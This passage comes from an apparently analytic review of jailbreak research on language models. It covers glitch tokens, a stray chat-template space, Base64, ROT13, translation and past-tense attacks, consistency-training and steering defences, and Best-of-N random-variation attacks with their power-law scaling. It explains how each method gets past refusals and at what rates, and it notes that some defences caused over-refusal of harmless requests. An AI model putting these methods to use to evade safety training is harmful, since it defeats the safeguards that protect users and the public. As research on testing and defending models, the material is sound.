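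The 64-token limit makes the 23.4% figure uncertain too. A model might give harmful details only after a fifty-word warning, and the judge would not receive them. A model might also begin by agreeing to help and then produce nonsense, and the judge might count this useless answer as unsafe. Still, 23.4% is the better estimate for a glitch token chosen at random, with one answer per request, on these three models. The 96.36% figure may be closer to what an attacker can achieve with well-chosen tokens, which also matters to a defender.

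### What the repair controls for

To show that a glitch token weakens refusals, a tester needs to know how often the model gives a harmful answer to the same request without the token. The GlitchPatch test has no such figure, nor one for requests with an ordinary rare word in place of the glitch token. It does have a partial control, because the repair changes the tokens but leaves the text alone. If $R$ is the unsafe rate in each condition, the full effect of adding a glitch token is

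$$R_{\mathrm{glitch}} - R_{\mathrm{plain}} = (R_{\mathrm{glitch}} - R_{\mathrm{repaired}}) + (R_{\mathrm{repaired}} - R_{\mathrm{plain}})$$

The first bracket is 23.4 − 6.1, or 17.3 percentage points, and the strangeness of the text cannot explain this difference. The second bracket is unknown. If the models gave unsafe answers to 2% of the plain requests, the added text would account for another 4.1 points. If they gave unsafe answers to 10%, the added text with repaired tokens would have made them slightly safer.

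An unsafe rate for altered requests means little without the rate for unaltered ones, which can be high enough to matter. In Lin and colleagues' study, a Mistral 7B model failed to refuse 21% of unaltered harmful requests. This figure can't simply be subtracted from the 30.9% in the GlitchPatch test, because the two studies used different requests and judges.

The 17.3-point difference probably understates the effect of changing the tokens, because some glitch tokens had no replacement and reached the model unchanged. For Qwen3.8-27B, GlitchPatch had a replacement for 89.2% of the listed tokens. If the remaining 10.8% kept the original unsafe rate of 22.1%, they would account for 2.4 of the 4.9 points left after repair, and the rate for requests whose tokens did change would be about 2.8%. Errors by the judge would also shrink the difference if they were equally common in both conditions,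 but they could exaggerate it if the judge more often mistook the odd replies to glitch tokens for harmful ones. The 93% agreement doesn't rule this out, because it is an overall figure.

Adding an ordinary rare word to a request would show whether any unexpected addition has a similar effect. The results for the repaired requests are partial evidence against this, since those requests contain the same odd strings and drew few unsafe answers. However, GlitchPatch had selected the replacement tokens because the models handled them well in repetition, spelling and length tests, so a rare word not selected this way would be a fairer comparison.

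The other repair methods help distinguish between two possible causes of unsafe answers, confusion and weaker refusals. If the only cause were the model's failure to read the token, a method that repaired more tokens should also prevent more unsafe answers. The averages below are for the three models in the safety test, and the last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Repair | Glitch tokens fixed | Unsafe rate afterwards | Relative reduction in unsafe answers |
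|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 26% | 21.2% | 9% |
| GlitchEdit | 60% | 8.8% | 62% |
| GlitchCleaner | 73% | 15.6% | 34% |
| GlitchPatch | 87% | 6.1% | 74% |

On each of the three models, GlitchCleaner fixed more tokens than GlitchEdit but prevented only about half as many unsafe answers. A model can therefore regain the ability to copy and spell a token without fully regaining its refusals. Tang and colleagues note that GlitchEdit targets unsafe behaviour directly. The gap could also arise because GlitchCleaner's add-on, which is trained on examples of correct answers, makes the model more willing to comply. Testing the add-on with plain harmful requests could check this.

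The finding in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* that glitch tokens transfer between models makes the cause harder to identify. If a string still weakens refusals in a model whose tokeniser splits it into ordinary fragments, its original token can't be the reason. Either the string itself has some effect, or the method of using it may work with almost any string. Transfer makes the attack more useful in practice, because an attacker could find tokens in an open model and use them against a closed one. It also makes the plain-request and rare-word controls more important.

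### Whether under-training is the cause

The GlitchPatch test used glitch tokens identified by their behaviour, and many of these may be well trained. Of the glitch tokens, 15% in Llama 3.1 70B and 29% in Mistral 7B had failed only the length test.

By a rough estimate, under-trained tokens could have accounted for at most 2.9 of the 13.2 points by which the repair reduced Llama's unsafe rate. Land and Bartolo confirmed 462 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 70B, and Tang and colleagues listed 15,878 glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 70B, whose vocabulary is the same size. If all 462 were on the later list, a random sample of 1,000 from that list would contain about 29 of them. The estimate assumes that all 29 drew an unsafe answer before the repair and a safe one afterwards.

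The estimate compares two versions of the model and uses Land and Bartolo's strict standard. But even if the true number of under-trained tokens were three times as high, they would explain less than 9 of the 13.2 points. Most of the effect must therefore come from tokens that the model handles badly but that aren't under-trained by this standard. Under-trained tokens may be more dangerous individually, but the published averages don't separate them out. Tang and colleagues could test this with their existing answers by sorting the unsafe ones according to each token's weights or which of the three tests it failed.

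### A stray space in the chat template

Refusals can also fail when every token is familiar. A chat program puts the user's message into a template that labels the user and the assistant and often includes standing instructions. A mistake in another experiment led Lin and colleagues to discover that a single space at the end of this template made the open model Vicuna 7B answer harmful requests. They then tested eleven models, with and without the space, on 100 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests.

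| Model | Unaltered template | Template with a space | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 100% | 97 |
| Guanaco 13B | 12% | 93% | 81 |
| Vicuna 13B | 1% | 72% | 71 |
| Guanaco 7B | 36% | 100% | 64 |
| ChatGLM 6B | 8% | 62% | 54 |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 58% | 37 |
| Falcon 7B | 73% | 84% | 11 |
| MPT 7B | 15% | 21% | 6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 3% | 3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 0 |
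| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 0 |

This study includes a control with unaltered requests, which the GlitchPatch test lacks. Falcon failed to refuse 84% of requests with the space, but it had already failed to refuse 73% without it, so the space doesn't explain most of the failures. Lin and colleagues count six of the eight smaller models as vulnerable, including Falcon and MPT. The effect is clear only in the other four of those six, since a difference of six requests in a hundred could easily be chance.

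Lin and colleagues used a keyword judge, checked 80 of its verdicts by hand and found 74 accurate. The judge was less reliable when they added punctuation marks instead of a space, because punctuation more often led to gibberish, which the judge counted as harmful. Most of the successes with the space seem to have been real. In a separate test, the space reduced Mistral 7B's accuracy on school mathematics only slightly, so the model could still do useful work while refusing far fewer harmful requests.

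Lin and colleagues attribute the effect to the contexts in which a lone space occurs in training text. Tokenisers usually merge a space with the word that follows it, so a space is seldom a separate token. When Lin and colleagues tokenised 10,000 documents from a large collection of web text, the lone space most often came before a number. They argue that the space therefore makes a number the likely next token, and the model begins a numbered list instead of a refusal. Consistent with this, none of the models began with a number when the template was unaltered, but many did when the space was added.

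Rarity alone can't explain why the attack works, because Vicuna and Guanaco use the same tokeniser as Llama 2, yet only Llama 2 was unaffected. Without the added space, Llama 2 began every answer with a space itself, which suggests that it had learned during fine-tuning to continue normally after one. To test this, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna 7B on the same 1,000 examples, adding a space before each example for only one copy. With the stray space in the template, that copy gave harmful answers to 23% of requests, compared with 99% for the other. This is the most direct evidence for the explanation, because the copies differed only in whether their fine-tuning had included the space. The protection was narrow, though, as other punctuation marks still worked.

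Safety training had not taught the models to refuse after a lone space, so the space falls in an under-optimised region. Lin and colleagues also searched Vicuna's whole vocabulary for single tokens with a similar effect. The five tokens chosen most often were all ordinary characters or punctuation, and they produced rates of 12% to 81%, against 3% with nothing added. Researchers who add only glitch tokens could easily mistake a general weakness of this kind for a property of glitch tokens, so they need to test ordinary tokens in the same position for comparison.

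The practical danger is limited because a user who can only type a message usually cannot change the end of the template. Lin and colleagues present the space as a way to study models, not as a realistic attack. But a company that runs an open model on its own servers could add the space by mistake and lose much of the model's safety training without noticing. Three of the eight model families in the study were released online without a template configuration, which would have made this mistake easier.

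### Evidence from newer models

The newest model Lin and colleagues tested was Llama 3, from 2024, and the space barely affected it. They couldn't test closed models thoroughly because they had no access to the templates. Their results therefore give little reason to expect the same failure in models from 2025 and 2026, but they don't rule it out, particularly in open models with less thorough safety training.

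Related weaknesses lasted beyond 2024. *Mind the Inconspicuous* (2025) found that special tokens marking the end of a text can affect whether a model refuses, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Qwen did not filter them from users' input. These tokens belong to the model's own formatting, so they resemble the stray space more than SolidGoldMagikarp. Because users could send them through a commercial interface, this weakness is easier to exploit than a fault in a template that only the provider controls.

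Li, Liu and Wu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, studied small character changes that leave a request readable to a person but get past a model's safety training. They tested five model families and attributed much of the problem to byte-pair encoding, which splits an altered safety-critical word into fragments. Three public safety training datasets did not contain words in this fragmented form. Here too, the fragments can be common tokens, and the gap is in what safety training covered.

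Qwen3.8-27B gives the clearest recent evidence in these experiments on the effect of glitch tokens themselves. Its unsafe rate fell from 22.1% to 4.9% when only the tokens changed, so the choice of tokens still affected refusals in an open model released in 2026. It would be easy to check whether the stray space also affects refusals by sending the same model a hundred harmful requests with and without it.

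## Attack experiments on requests that safety training did not cover

The stray space and the fragmented words both got past refusals without any rare token. Two common explanations for such failures come from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), a study of GPT-4 and two other chatbots.

One explanation is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can make these aims conflict. The other is mismatched generalisation, where the model can understand a form of request but never learned to refuse harmful requests in that form.

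The assistant that declines questions about football in English but answers them in Welsh is an example of mismatched generalisation. Competing objectives could make it answer even in English. Someone might ask for the offside rule and tell it to begin its answer with "Certainly, the offside rule says". The assistant has also learned to follow harmless instructions, and a refusal would read very oddly after that opening.

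Adding Welsh examples to safety training may well fix the failures in Welsh, but Wei and colleagues argue that more data or a larger model will not remove a conflict between objectives. They point to InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, whose published training method penalises the model for moving far from its pre-trained behaviour even while it learns to refuse.

### Telling the two explanations apart

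An experiment can separate the two explanations by changing one thing at a time. To test for competing objectives, the tester keeps the request and replaces the suspect instruction with a similar one that does not make refusing harder. If harmful answers become rarer, the conflict contributed to the attack's success. To test for mismatched generalisation, the tester first checks that the model can read the new form of the request, then removes all added instructions and changes only the form.

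Wei and colleagues ran comparisons of both kinds. They used 32 harmful requests based on the developers' red-teaming, set randomness to zero and labelled each answer by hand as either harmful and on topic, a refusal, or unclear. They did not score the accuracy of harmful answers. Some of the requests were in Base64, a standard way to encode data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

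| Change to the request | Harmful answers, GPT-4 (of 32) | Harmful answers, Claude v1.3 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Instruction to open with an agreeable phrase | 7 | 0 |
| Instruction to open with a neutral greeting | 2 | 0 |
| Rules against the usual wording of refusals | 8 | 5 |
| The same rules reversed | 0 | 0 |
| Request in Base64, nothing added | 5 | 1 |
| Request in Base64 with instructions, answer in plain text | 3 | 0 |
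| Request in plain text, answer in Base64 | 2 | 1 |
| Request and answer both in Base64 | 11 | 12 |

The rules against refusal wording give the clearest evidence for competing objectives, because the reversed rules produced no harmful answers. The comparison of opening phrases also supports this explanation, but a difference of five requests could be due to chance.

The evidence for mismatched generalisation on its own is weaker. Encoded requests with nothing added drew five harmful answers from GPT-4, compared with one for plain text, and the difference for Claude was a single request. The large increase came only when the answer was in Base64 too. To Wei and colleagues, this suggests that the beginning of an answer helps steer the model towards or away from refusing. The agreeable opening phrase exploits the same effect, so Base64 fits both explanations. They also say that encoding the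 request matters more than encoding the answer, but the counts barely support this, with three requests against two for GPT-4 and none against one for Claude.

Combining methods was more effective. One attack put the agreeable opening, the rules against refusing and Base64 into a single prompt, and Claude gave harmful answers to 21 of the 32 requests. Separately, the three methods had succeeded 0, 5 and 12 times, so they covered at most 17 different requests, and at least four requests must have succeeded only with the combination. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) suggests that combinations work better because they take a request further from the examples in safety training than any of their parts does. That may be right, but this combination also adds conflicting instructions, which could explain its success equally well.

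Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their account only indirectly, because they had no access to the training of GPT-4 or Claude. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two explanations a prominent hypothesis and said the causes were not sufficiently understood.

### Languages, the past tense and encoded text

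The best-known study of attacks that use translation is *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, by Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023). They translated harmful English requests into languages with little training text and sent them to GPT-4. For 79% of the requests, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer in at least one of four such languages, compared with under 1% in English.

The most comparable later measurement is the 2026 language test by Nguyen and colleagues, which found a success rate of 2.7% or 96.0%, depending on the judge. The models and requests also differed from those in the 2023 study, so we can't conclude from the lower figure that the problem has gone away. But the wide gap between judges is a good reason to check how any high success rate for translated requests was measured.

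In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) changed only the grammar of harmful requests, so that each asked how people did something in the past. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of the direct requests, but to 88% when they allowed twenty rewordings of each. Past-tense questions are ordinary text for a language model, so gaps in the coverage of safety training are not limited to strange text. They also found that fine-tuning on past-tense examples could close the gap. Developers have been able to do this since 2024, so the 88% figure does not show how a current model would behave.

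The 2023 results above for encoded text are also out of date. In the 2026 red-team study of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, the attacks that worked no longer relied on encoding. This is consistent with Anthropic having extended its safety training to common encodings, although a separate filter could have the same effect. The character changes that Li, Liu and Wu tested suggest that subtler changes to the text may remain a problem.

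### When a weak model looks safe

A model can also produce few harmful answers because it does not understand the question. Wei and colleagues recorded unclear answers separately, so readers can see when this may have happened. The table includes ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet.

| Model and encoding | Harmful | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
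| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Base64 | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-4, Base64 | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3, ROT13 | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-4, ROT13 | 16% | 22% | 62% |

GPT-4 could read Base64, but its safety training held for only two thirds of the 32 requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a clear reply to only three, and one of those replies was harmful. Counting only harmful answers is therefore misleading, because it makes GPT-3.5 Turbo seem about ten times as safe as GPT-4 against Base64.

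GPT-4's results show the same effect. Its rate of harmful answers was half as high for ROT13 as for Base64, but this was because it read ROT13 poorly, not because its safety training made it refuse more reliably. Only twelve of its replies to ROT13 were clear, and five of those (42%) were harmful. For Base64, 32 replies were clear, and eleven of those (34%) were harmful.

If a model gives harmful answers only to requests it understands, its attack success rate is

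$$R = c\,v$$

where $c$ is the share of requests that it understands and $v$ is the share of those that it answers harmfully. Suppose a weak model understands 5% of encoded requests and complies with 60% of them. Its success rate is 3%. A stronger model understands every request and complies with 30%, so its rate is 30%. The stronger model is half as likely to comply with a request it understands, yet it looks ten times as dangerous.

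This threshold applies only when the model needs some skill to read the request. One popular role-play attack, written in ordinary English, worked better on the weaker model, succeeding on 97% of the requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4.

Wei and colleagues conclude that larger models will keep acquiring abilities that safety training has to cover, and that safety mechanisms must be as capable as the models they protect. A filter that cannot decode Base64, for example, cannot recognise a harmful request written in it. Existing detectors, which are meant to catch jailbreaks before the model answers, seem to be weaker against attacks that exploit mismatched generalisation. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list 19 earlier detectors and classify 18 as covering attacks based on competing objectives,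 but only ten as covering mismatched generalisation. They made this classification themselves, in a paper that introduces a competing detector, and it does not come from testing all 19 in the same way.

### A comprehension test with harmless requests

A tester can check whether a low success rate reflects refusal or inability by sending harmless requests in the same unusual form. Wei and colleagues put a single harmless question through each of their attacks. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not answer it in Base64, which supports the view that it had not understood the harmful requests either.

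The results of such a test have to be read together with the results for harmful requests.

| Harmless requests in the form | Harmful requests in the form | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly answered | Mostly refused | Safety training covers the form |
| Mostly answered | Often answered | Safety training does not cover the form |
| Mostly misunderstood | Few harmful answers | The model cannot read the form, so its safety is unknown |
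| Mostly refused | Mostly refused | The model rejects the form, whatever the content |

Claude v1.3 was an example of the last case. It gave no harmful answers to attacks that relied mainly on role play, but it also refused the harmless question in the same role-play wording. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play, and this training had apparently taught it to avoid the format. The training did not protect it against other methods, since for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the attacks they tried got a harmful answer.

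A single riddle is too small a test, because a model may decode a short question but fail on a long technical one. The harmless requests should match the harmful ones in length, vocabulary and difficulty, and there should be enough of them to estimate a rate.

The test would also have helped interpret the language results of Nguyen and colleagues, where one model often translated the request instead of answering it. If the model had also translated a harmless question about cooking, its low rate of harmful answers would be weak evidence that it was refusing harmful requests. The problem can affect large models too. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) list failure to interpret the altered prompts as one possible reason why three larger systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it.

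### Teaching a model to ignore the wrapping

If a model refuses a plain request but answers the same request in a role-play story, its refusal can be used as training data. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller open models. They took harmful requests from a public collection and wrapped them in material such as role play, text added before or after, or a long list of harmless requests. They kept only cases where the model refused the plain version and answered the wrapped one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model.

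The main method trains the model to answer the wrapped request with the same refusal, word for word, that it gives to the plain-text request. A variant instead trains the model's internal activity at the end of the wrapped request to match its activity at the end of the plain one. A third method, included for comparison, trains the model on refusals written by an older model. The results below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode off. The two columns for harmless requests show results on test questions that sound dangerous but are not.

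| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Own refusals | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Internal activity | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Older model's refusals | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Training on only about a thousand examples of the model's own refusals almost eliminated successful attacks on ClearHarm. However, the model also stopped answering a quarter of the harmless requests in the last column. Ordinary users would see fewer unnecessary refusals, because the harmless requests in these tests all resemble harmful ones. Irpan and colleagues left out the harmless examples that developers usually mix into such training, and they expect that including them would reduce the unnecessary refusals. That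 is plausible, but adding them might also bring back some of the harmful answers.

The older model's refusals may be the better choice for some products. More attacks succeeded with them than with the model's own refusals, but the model's answer rate on harmless WildJailbreak requests fell by about 11 percentage points instead of 25.

The low rates do not show how well the model would resist a wholly unfamiliar kind of attack. The tests included some kinds of jailbreak that were in the model's training and some that were not, and the averages combine the two.

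### Training on the model's own attempts

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that copying fixed refusals makes a model memorise their wording. In their version, the model writes its own answer to the wrapped request at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, then scores each token of that answer:

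$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the wrapped request and $x$ the plain one, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_T$ the frozen copy, and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$. Suppose the model in training gives the opening word of a helpful answer a probability of 0.5, while the frozen copy, which is about to refuse, gives it 0.005. The difference in log-probability is log 100, about 4.6, and training lowers the word's probability. Where the two models agree, the difference is zero and the token adds nothing to the penalty.

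Han and colleagues trained three open models on only 100 harmful requests, each paired with a role-play or scenario version. Each model went through the requests several times and wrote several answers on each pass, so its training used between 1,500 and 14,400 answers.

The new training method and the older one gave almost the same results against a fixed set of attacks on 100 other requests. The untrained models gave harmful answers to 32 to 38% of the requests, compared with 0 to 4% after the older training and 0 to 1% after the new. The methods differed more when Han and colleagues trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. The attacker had eight sessions of five rounds for each of 83 harmful requests, and it received information on how its earlier attempts in a session had failed. The table also gives scores on graduate-level science questions, school and competition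 mathematics, and a test of following instructions.

| Model | Training | Adaptive attack success | Science | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| | Fixed refusals | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| | Own attempts | 0.0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| | Fixed refusals | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
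| | Own attempts | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| | Fixed refusals | 0.0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| | Own attempts | 0.0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

The perfect defence of gpt-oss-20b after training on fixed refusals shows how inability can look like safety. The model scored 3.5% on the four-option science questions, where guessing would give 25%, so it had largely stopped giving usable answers, including harmful ones. Han and colleagues say that it also refused far more than it should.

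Training on the model's own attempts did much less damage and gave better protection on both Qwen models. But "minimal" in the title is too strong, because Qwen3-8B lost 19 percentage points in science and 22 in mathematics, and all three models became worse at following instructions. Where none of the 83 requests succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%.

The 83 test requests were new to the defended models, but the attacker started from examples of the same role-play and scenario attacks that the defence had used for training. Han and colleagues deliberately left out other families of attack, such as ciphers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the refusals carry over to new harmful subjects, but not that they would carry over to requests in Zulu or Base64.

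### Attack families outside the training set

A test of whether a defence works against new kinds of attack has to leave whole families of attack out of training. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on AlphaSteer, a defence that shifts a model's internal activity towards refusal when a request looks like an attack, without changing the model's weights. They fitted AlphaSteer to a Mistral 7B model four times, using more attack families each time, and tested each version on all six families.

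The numbers below are scores on StrongREJECT, an automated scale on which lower is safer. A refusal scores zero, and other answers score higher the more convincing and specific they are. Bold marks the families used in training, which are inferred from the published averages for unseen attacks.

| Training families | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | **8.78** | 35.78 | 27.13 | 38.47 | 41.26 | 18.80 |
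| Two | **8.12** | **1.89** | 24.39 | 37.45 | 38.38 | 16.67 |
| Three | **8.43** | **1.52** | **4.21** | 35.66 | 36.72 | 16.38 |
| All six | **8.22** | **1.84** | **3.40** | **7.77** | **7.20** | **6.75** |

Each attack family's score fell sharply when that family was added to the training set, but hardly changed before then. AutoDAN's score fell from 35.78 to 1.89 once training included examples of it. The score for PAIR, which uses a second model to rewrite the request, fell only from 38.47 to 35.66 as the number of training families rose from one to three. The average score for the three families that stayed unseen until the end fell from 32.8 to 29.6. A developer who tested only on the training families would therefore have overestimated how well the defence worked against other attacks.

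The result covers one defence on one fairly old model, and most of these attacks use optimisation rather than being low-effort baselines. The table also has no row for the undefended model, so it does not show whether the defence gave any protection against unseen families. Chen and colleagues use the failure to motivate their own method, which needs no examples of jailbreaks. It searches for changes in the model's internal activity that turn a refusal into compliance, then trains the defence against them. They report attack success rates mostly below 5% across the same six families on three models, but these families were well known when they designed the method, and attacks invented later would be a harder test.

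### Whether safety training is shallow everywhere

Irpan and colleagues summarise a rival account by Qi and colleagues (2024), in which safety training acts mainly on the first few words of an answer. On this account, if an attacker gets the model past those words without a refusal, the rest of the attack becomes much easier, whatever the form of the request.

Several results fit the shallow account. An instruction to open with an agreeable phrase seems to work by replacing the words that would start a refusal. The stray space similarly put a number where the refusal would have started. However, nearly every successful attack produces an answer that does not open with a refusal, so the missing refusal alone does not support the shallow account over a coverage gap.

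A better test would use plain English requests that the model reliably refuses. With an open model, the tester can write the first few words of a compliant answer and let the model continue. If safety training is shallow, the model should often complete the harmful answer, even though its training covered the request. If the only weakness is poor coverage of unusual forms of request, the model should refuse.

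Training experiments could further separate the accounts. Qi and colleagues propose training on examples in which a refusal begins at a random point inside a harmful answer, so that the model learns to stop even after it has started to comply. A developer could train a model on such examples in plain English only, then test it on harmful requests in Base64, in the past tense and in a less widely used language. A large improvement in all three would favour the shallow account. Continued failure in these forms until the model was trained on each one would favour a coverage gap.

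The existing evidence on repairs tends to favour broader coverage. Training on past-tense examples fixed the weakness to past-tense requests, training with an added space protected Vicuna against the space but not against other punctuation, and AlphaSteer improved family by family. This support is indirect, because AlphaSteer is an addition to the model rather than safety training, and none of these experiments tested late refusals as an alternative.

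The coverage-gap and shallow-training accounts may also describe different stages of the same failure. When a model receives an encoded request with no other instructions, a coverage gap can explain why it fails to start with a refusal, but shallow training cannot by itself, because the model has not yet written anything. Shallow training explains why the model does not stop once it has started answering, even when the harmful content is plainly visible in its output. Irpan and colleagues note that the remedies are compatible, and suggest training a model to switch to its plain-text refusal from a random point in its answer to the wrapped request.

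## Repeated random variation of a request

Each attack described so far puts a request into one chosen form, such as Base64 or the past tense. An attacker who does not know which form will work can instead change the request at random and keep trying. The attacker needs only one success, so a model that refuses 99 times out of 100 may still give the answer.

### Best-of-N

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) automated this approach in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. A program makes superficial random changes to a request, such as altered capitals and misspellings that leave it readable, and sends it to the model. A judge checks whether the answer is harmful. If it is not, the program makes a new random version of the original request and tries again, up to N times. The program does not use earlier results to choose new versions, so this is a baseline attack and not an adaptive one.

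Hughes and colleagues used 159 requests from the public HarmBench collection and checked by hand every answer their automated judge flagged. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

| Model | 50 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 54.5% | 64.1% | 85.1% | 94.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 57.9% | 65.8% | 84.8% | 92.5% |
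| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 49.4% | 74.4% | 88.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.5% | 41.2% | 62.7% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12.4% | 18.4% | 41.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.7% | 11.1% | 29.6% | 49.7% |

When each request was sent once, unaltered, 0.6% succeeded with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none with Gemini 1.5 Pro. All six models date from 2024, so these rates do not describe current systems.

Random variation is only a minimum test of robustness. Cygnet, a commercial model with extra defences, gave harmful answers to 5% of the requests under the standard attack. After Hughes and colleagues adjusted the system prompt to suit the attack, that rose to 67%.

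They found that the success rate followed a simple curve:

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}_N) = aN^{-b}$$

This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in the number of tries multiplies the left-hand side by the same factor. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the left-hand side is 0.89 at 100 tries, 0.47 at 1,000 and 0.25 at 10,000, so the factor is about 0.53 each time and $b$ is about 0.28. Extrapolating from the first two values gives a success rate of 78.2% at 10,000 tries, very close to the measured 78.0%.

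Curves fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the success rates for text after 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions tended to be too low for the most vulnerable models, partly because the procedure assumed that any request that had not yet succeeded never would.

### From one try to many

The growth follows from elementary probability. If request $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$ on each independent try, the expected success rate over $n$ requests is

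$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}_N] = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^N$$

With one try, this is the average of the $p_i$. With more tries, it also depends on how spread out the $p_i$ are, so two models with the same one-try rate can have different rates after several tries.

| Tries | Every request has p = 0.01 | One request in a hundred has p = 1, the rest have p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
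| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 1% |

For a given average one-try success rate, the success rate over many tries grows fastest when every request has the same chance of succeeding. A tester who knows only the one-try rate can therefore calculate the maximum many-try rate, but the true rate may lie anywhere between the one-try rate and that maximum.

Real models show the same effect. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 answers to each of 100 requests from two Llama 2 chat models at each of 49 settings for output randomness. The one-try success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the success rate over 49 tries rose with randomness. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests and raised it for others from almost zero to slightly more. These changes roughly cancelled out in the one-try average, but the small increases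 made a large difference to the rate over 49 tries.

### How a spread of chances produces a power law

For a single request, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. If each try succeeds with probability $p = 0.5$, that chance is about 0.1% after ten tries. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how these exponential curves can average out to a slower power law across many requests. The average failure rate falls slowly because requests with a very small success probability $p_i$ are still likely to fail after many tries.

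The simplest example has the $p_i$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N\,dp = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

This gives 10% after 9 tries, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. The requests that have not succeeded after $N$ tries are mostly those with $p$ below about $1/N$, and when $p$ is spread evenly, about $1/N$ of requests fall in that range.

Other spreads give other exponents. Suppose the density of requests near zero is $Cp^{b-1}$, where $C$ is a constant. For small $p$, $(1-p)^N$ is close to $e^{-Np}$, and substituting $u = Np$ gives the average failure rate for large $N$:

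$$\int_0^\infty Cp^{b-1}e^{-Np}\,dp = CN^{-b}\int_0^\infty u^{b-1}e^{-u}\,du = C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b}$$

The last integral, $\Gamma(b)$, is a constant. An even spread has $b = 1$. If $b$ is 0.5, more requests lie close to zero, and cutting the failure rate to a tenth takes a hundred times as many tries. When the success rate is close to 1, its negative logarithm almost equals the failure rate, so this is the curve that Hughes and colleagues fitted.

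Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation against the Best-of-N data. Individual requests did follow exponential curves, and for most models the distribution of $p_i$ had the required tail near zero. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Its success rate rose faster than any power law because every request succeeded within the permitted number of tries, so there was no tail of very hard requests to slow the rise in the average.

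If the distribution of $p_i$ determines the curve, a tester can estimate the distribution from a short run and calculate the rest. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, for this estimate. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Putting each request's observed success rate directly into the formula gave an error of 12.04 points, because this treats a request with no success in 100 tries as impossible. In one test of random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini, the true rate was 92.6%. The Beta method predicted 89.4%, and the direct method predicted 77.2%.

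Feng and colleagues' formula implies that risk grows more slowly when the exponent is small, although they say the opposite. If 30% of requests have still not succeeded after 100 tries, the share after 1,000 tries is 12% with an exponent of 0.4 and 19% with an exponent of 0.2.

### The trap model

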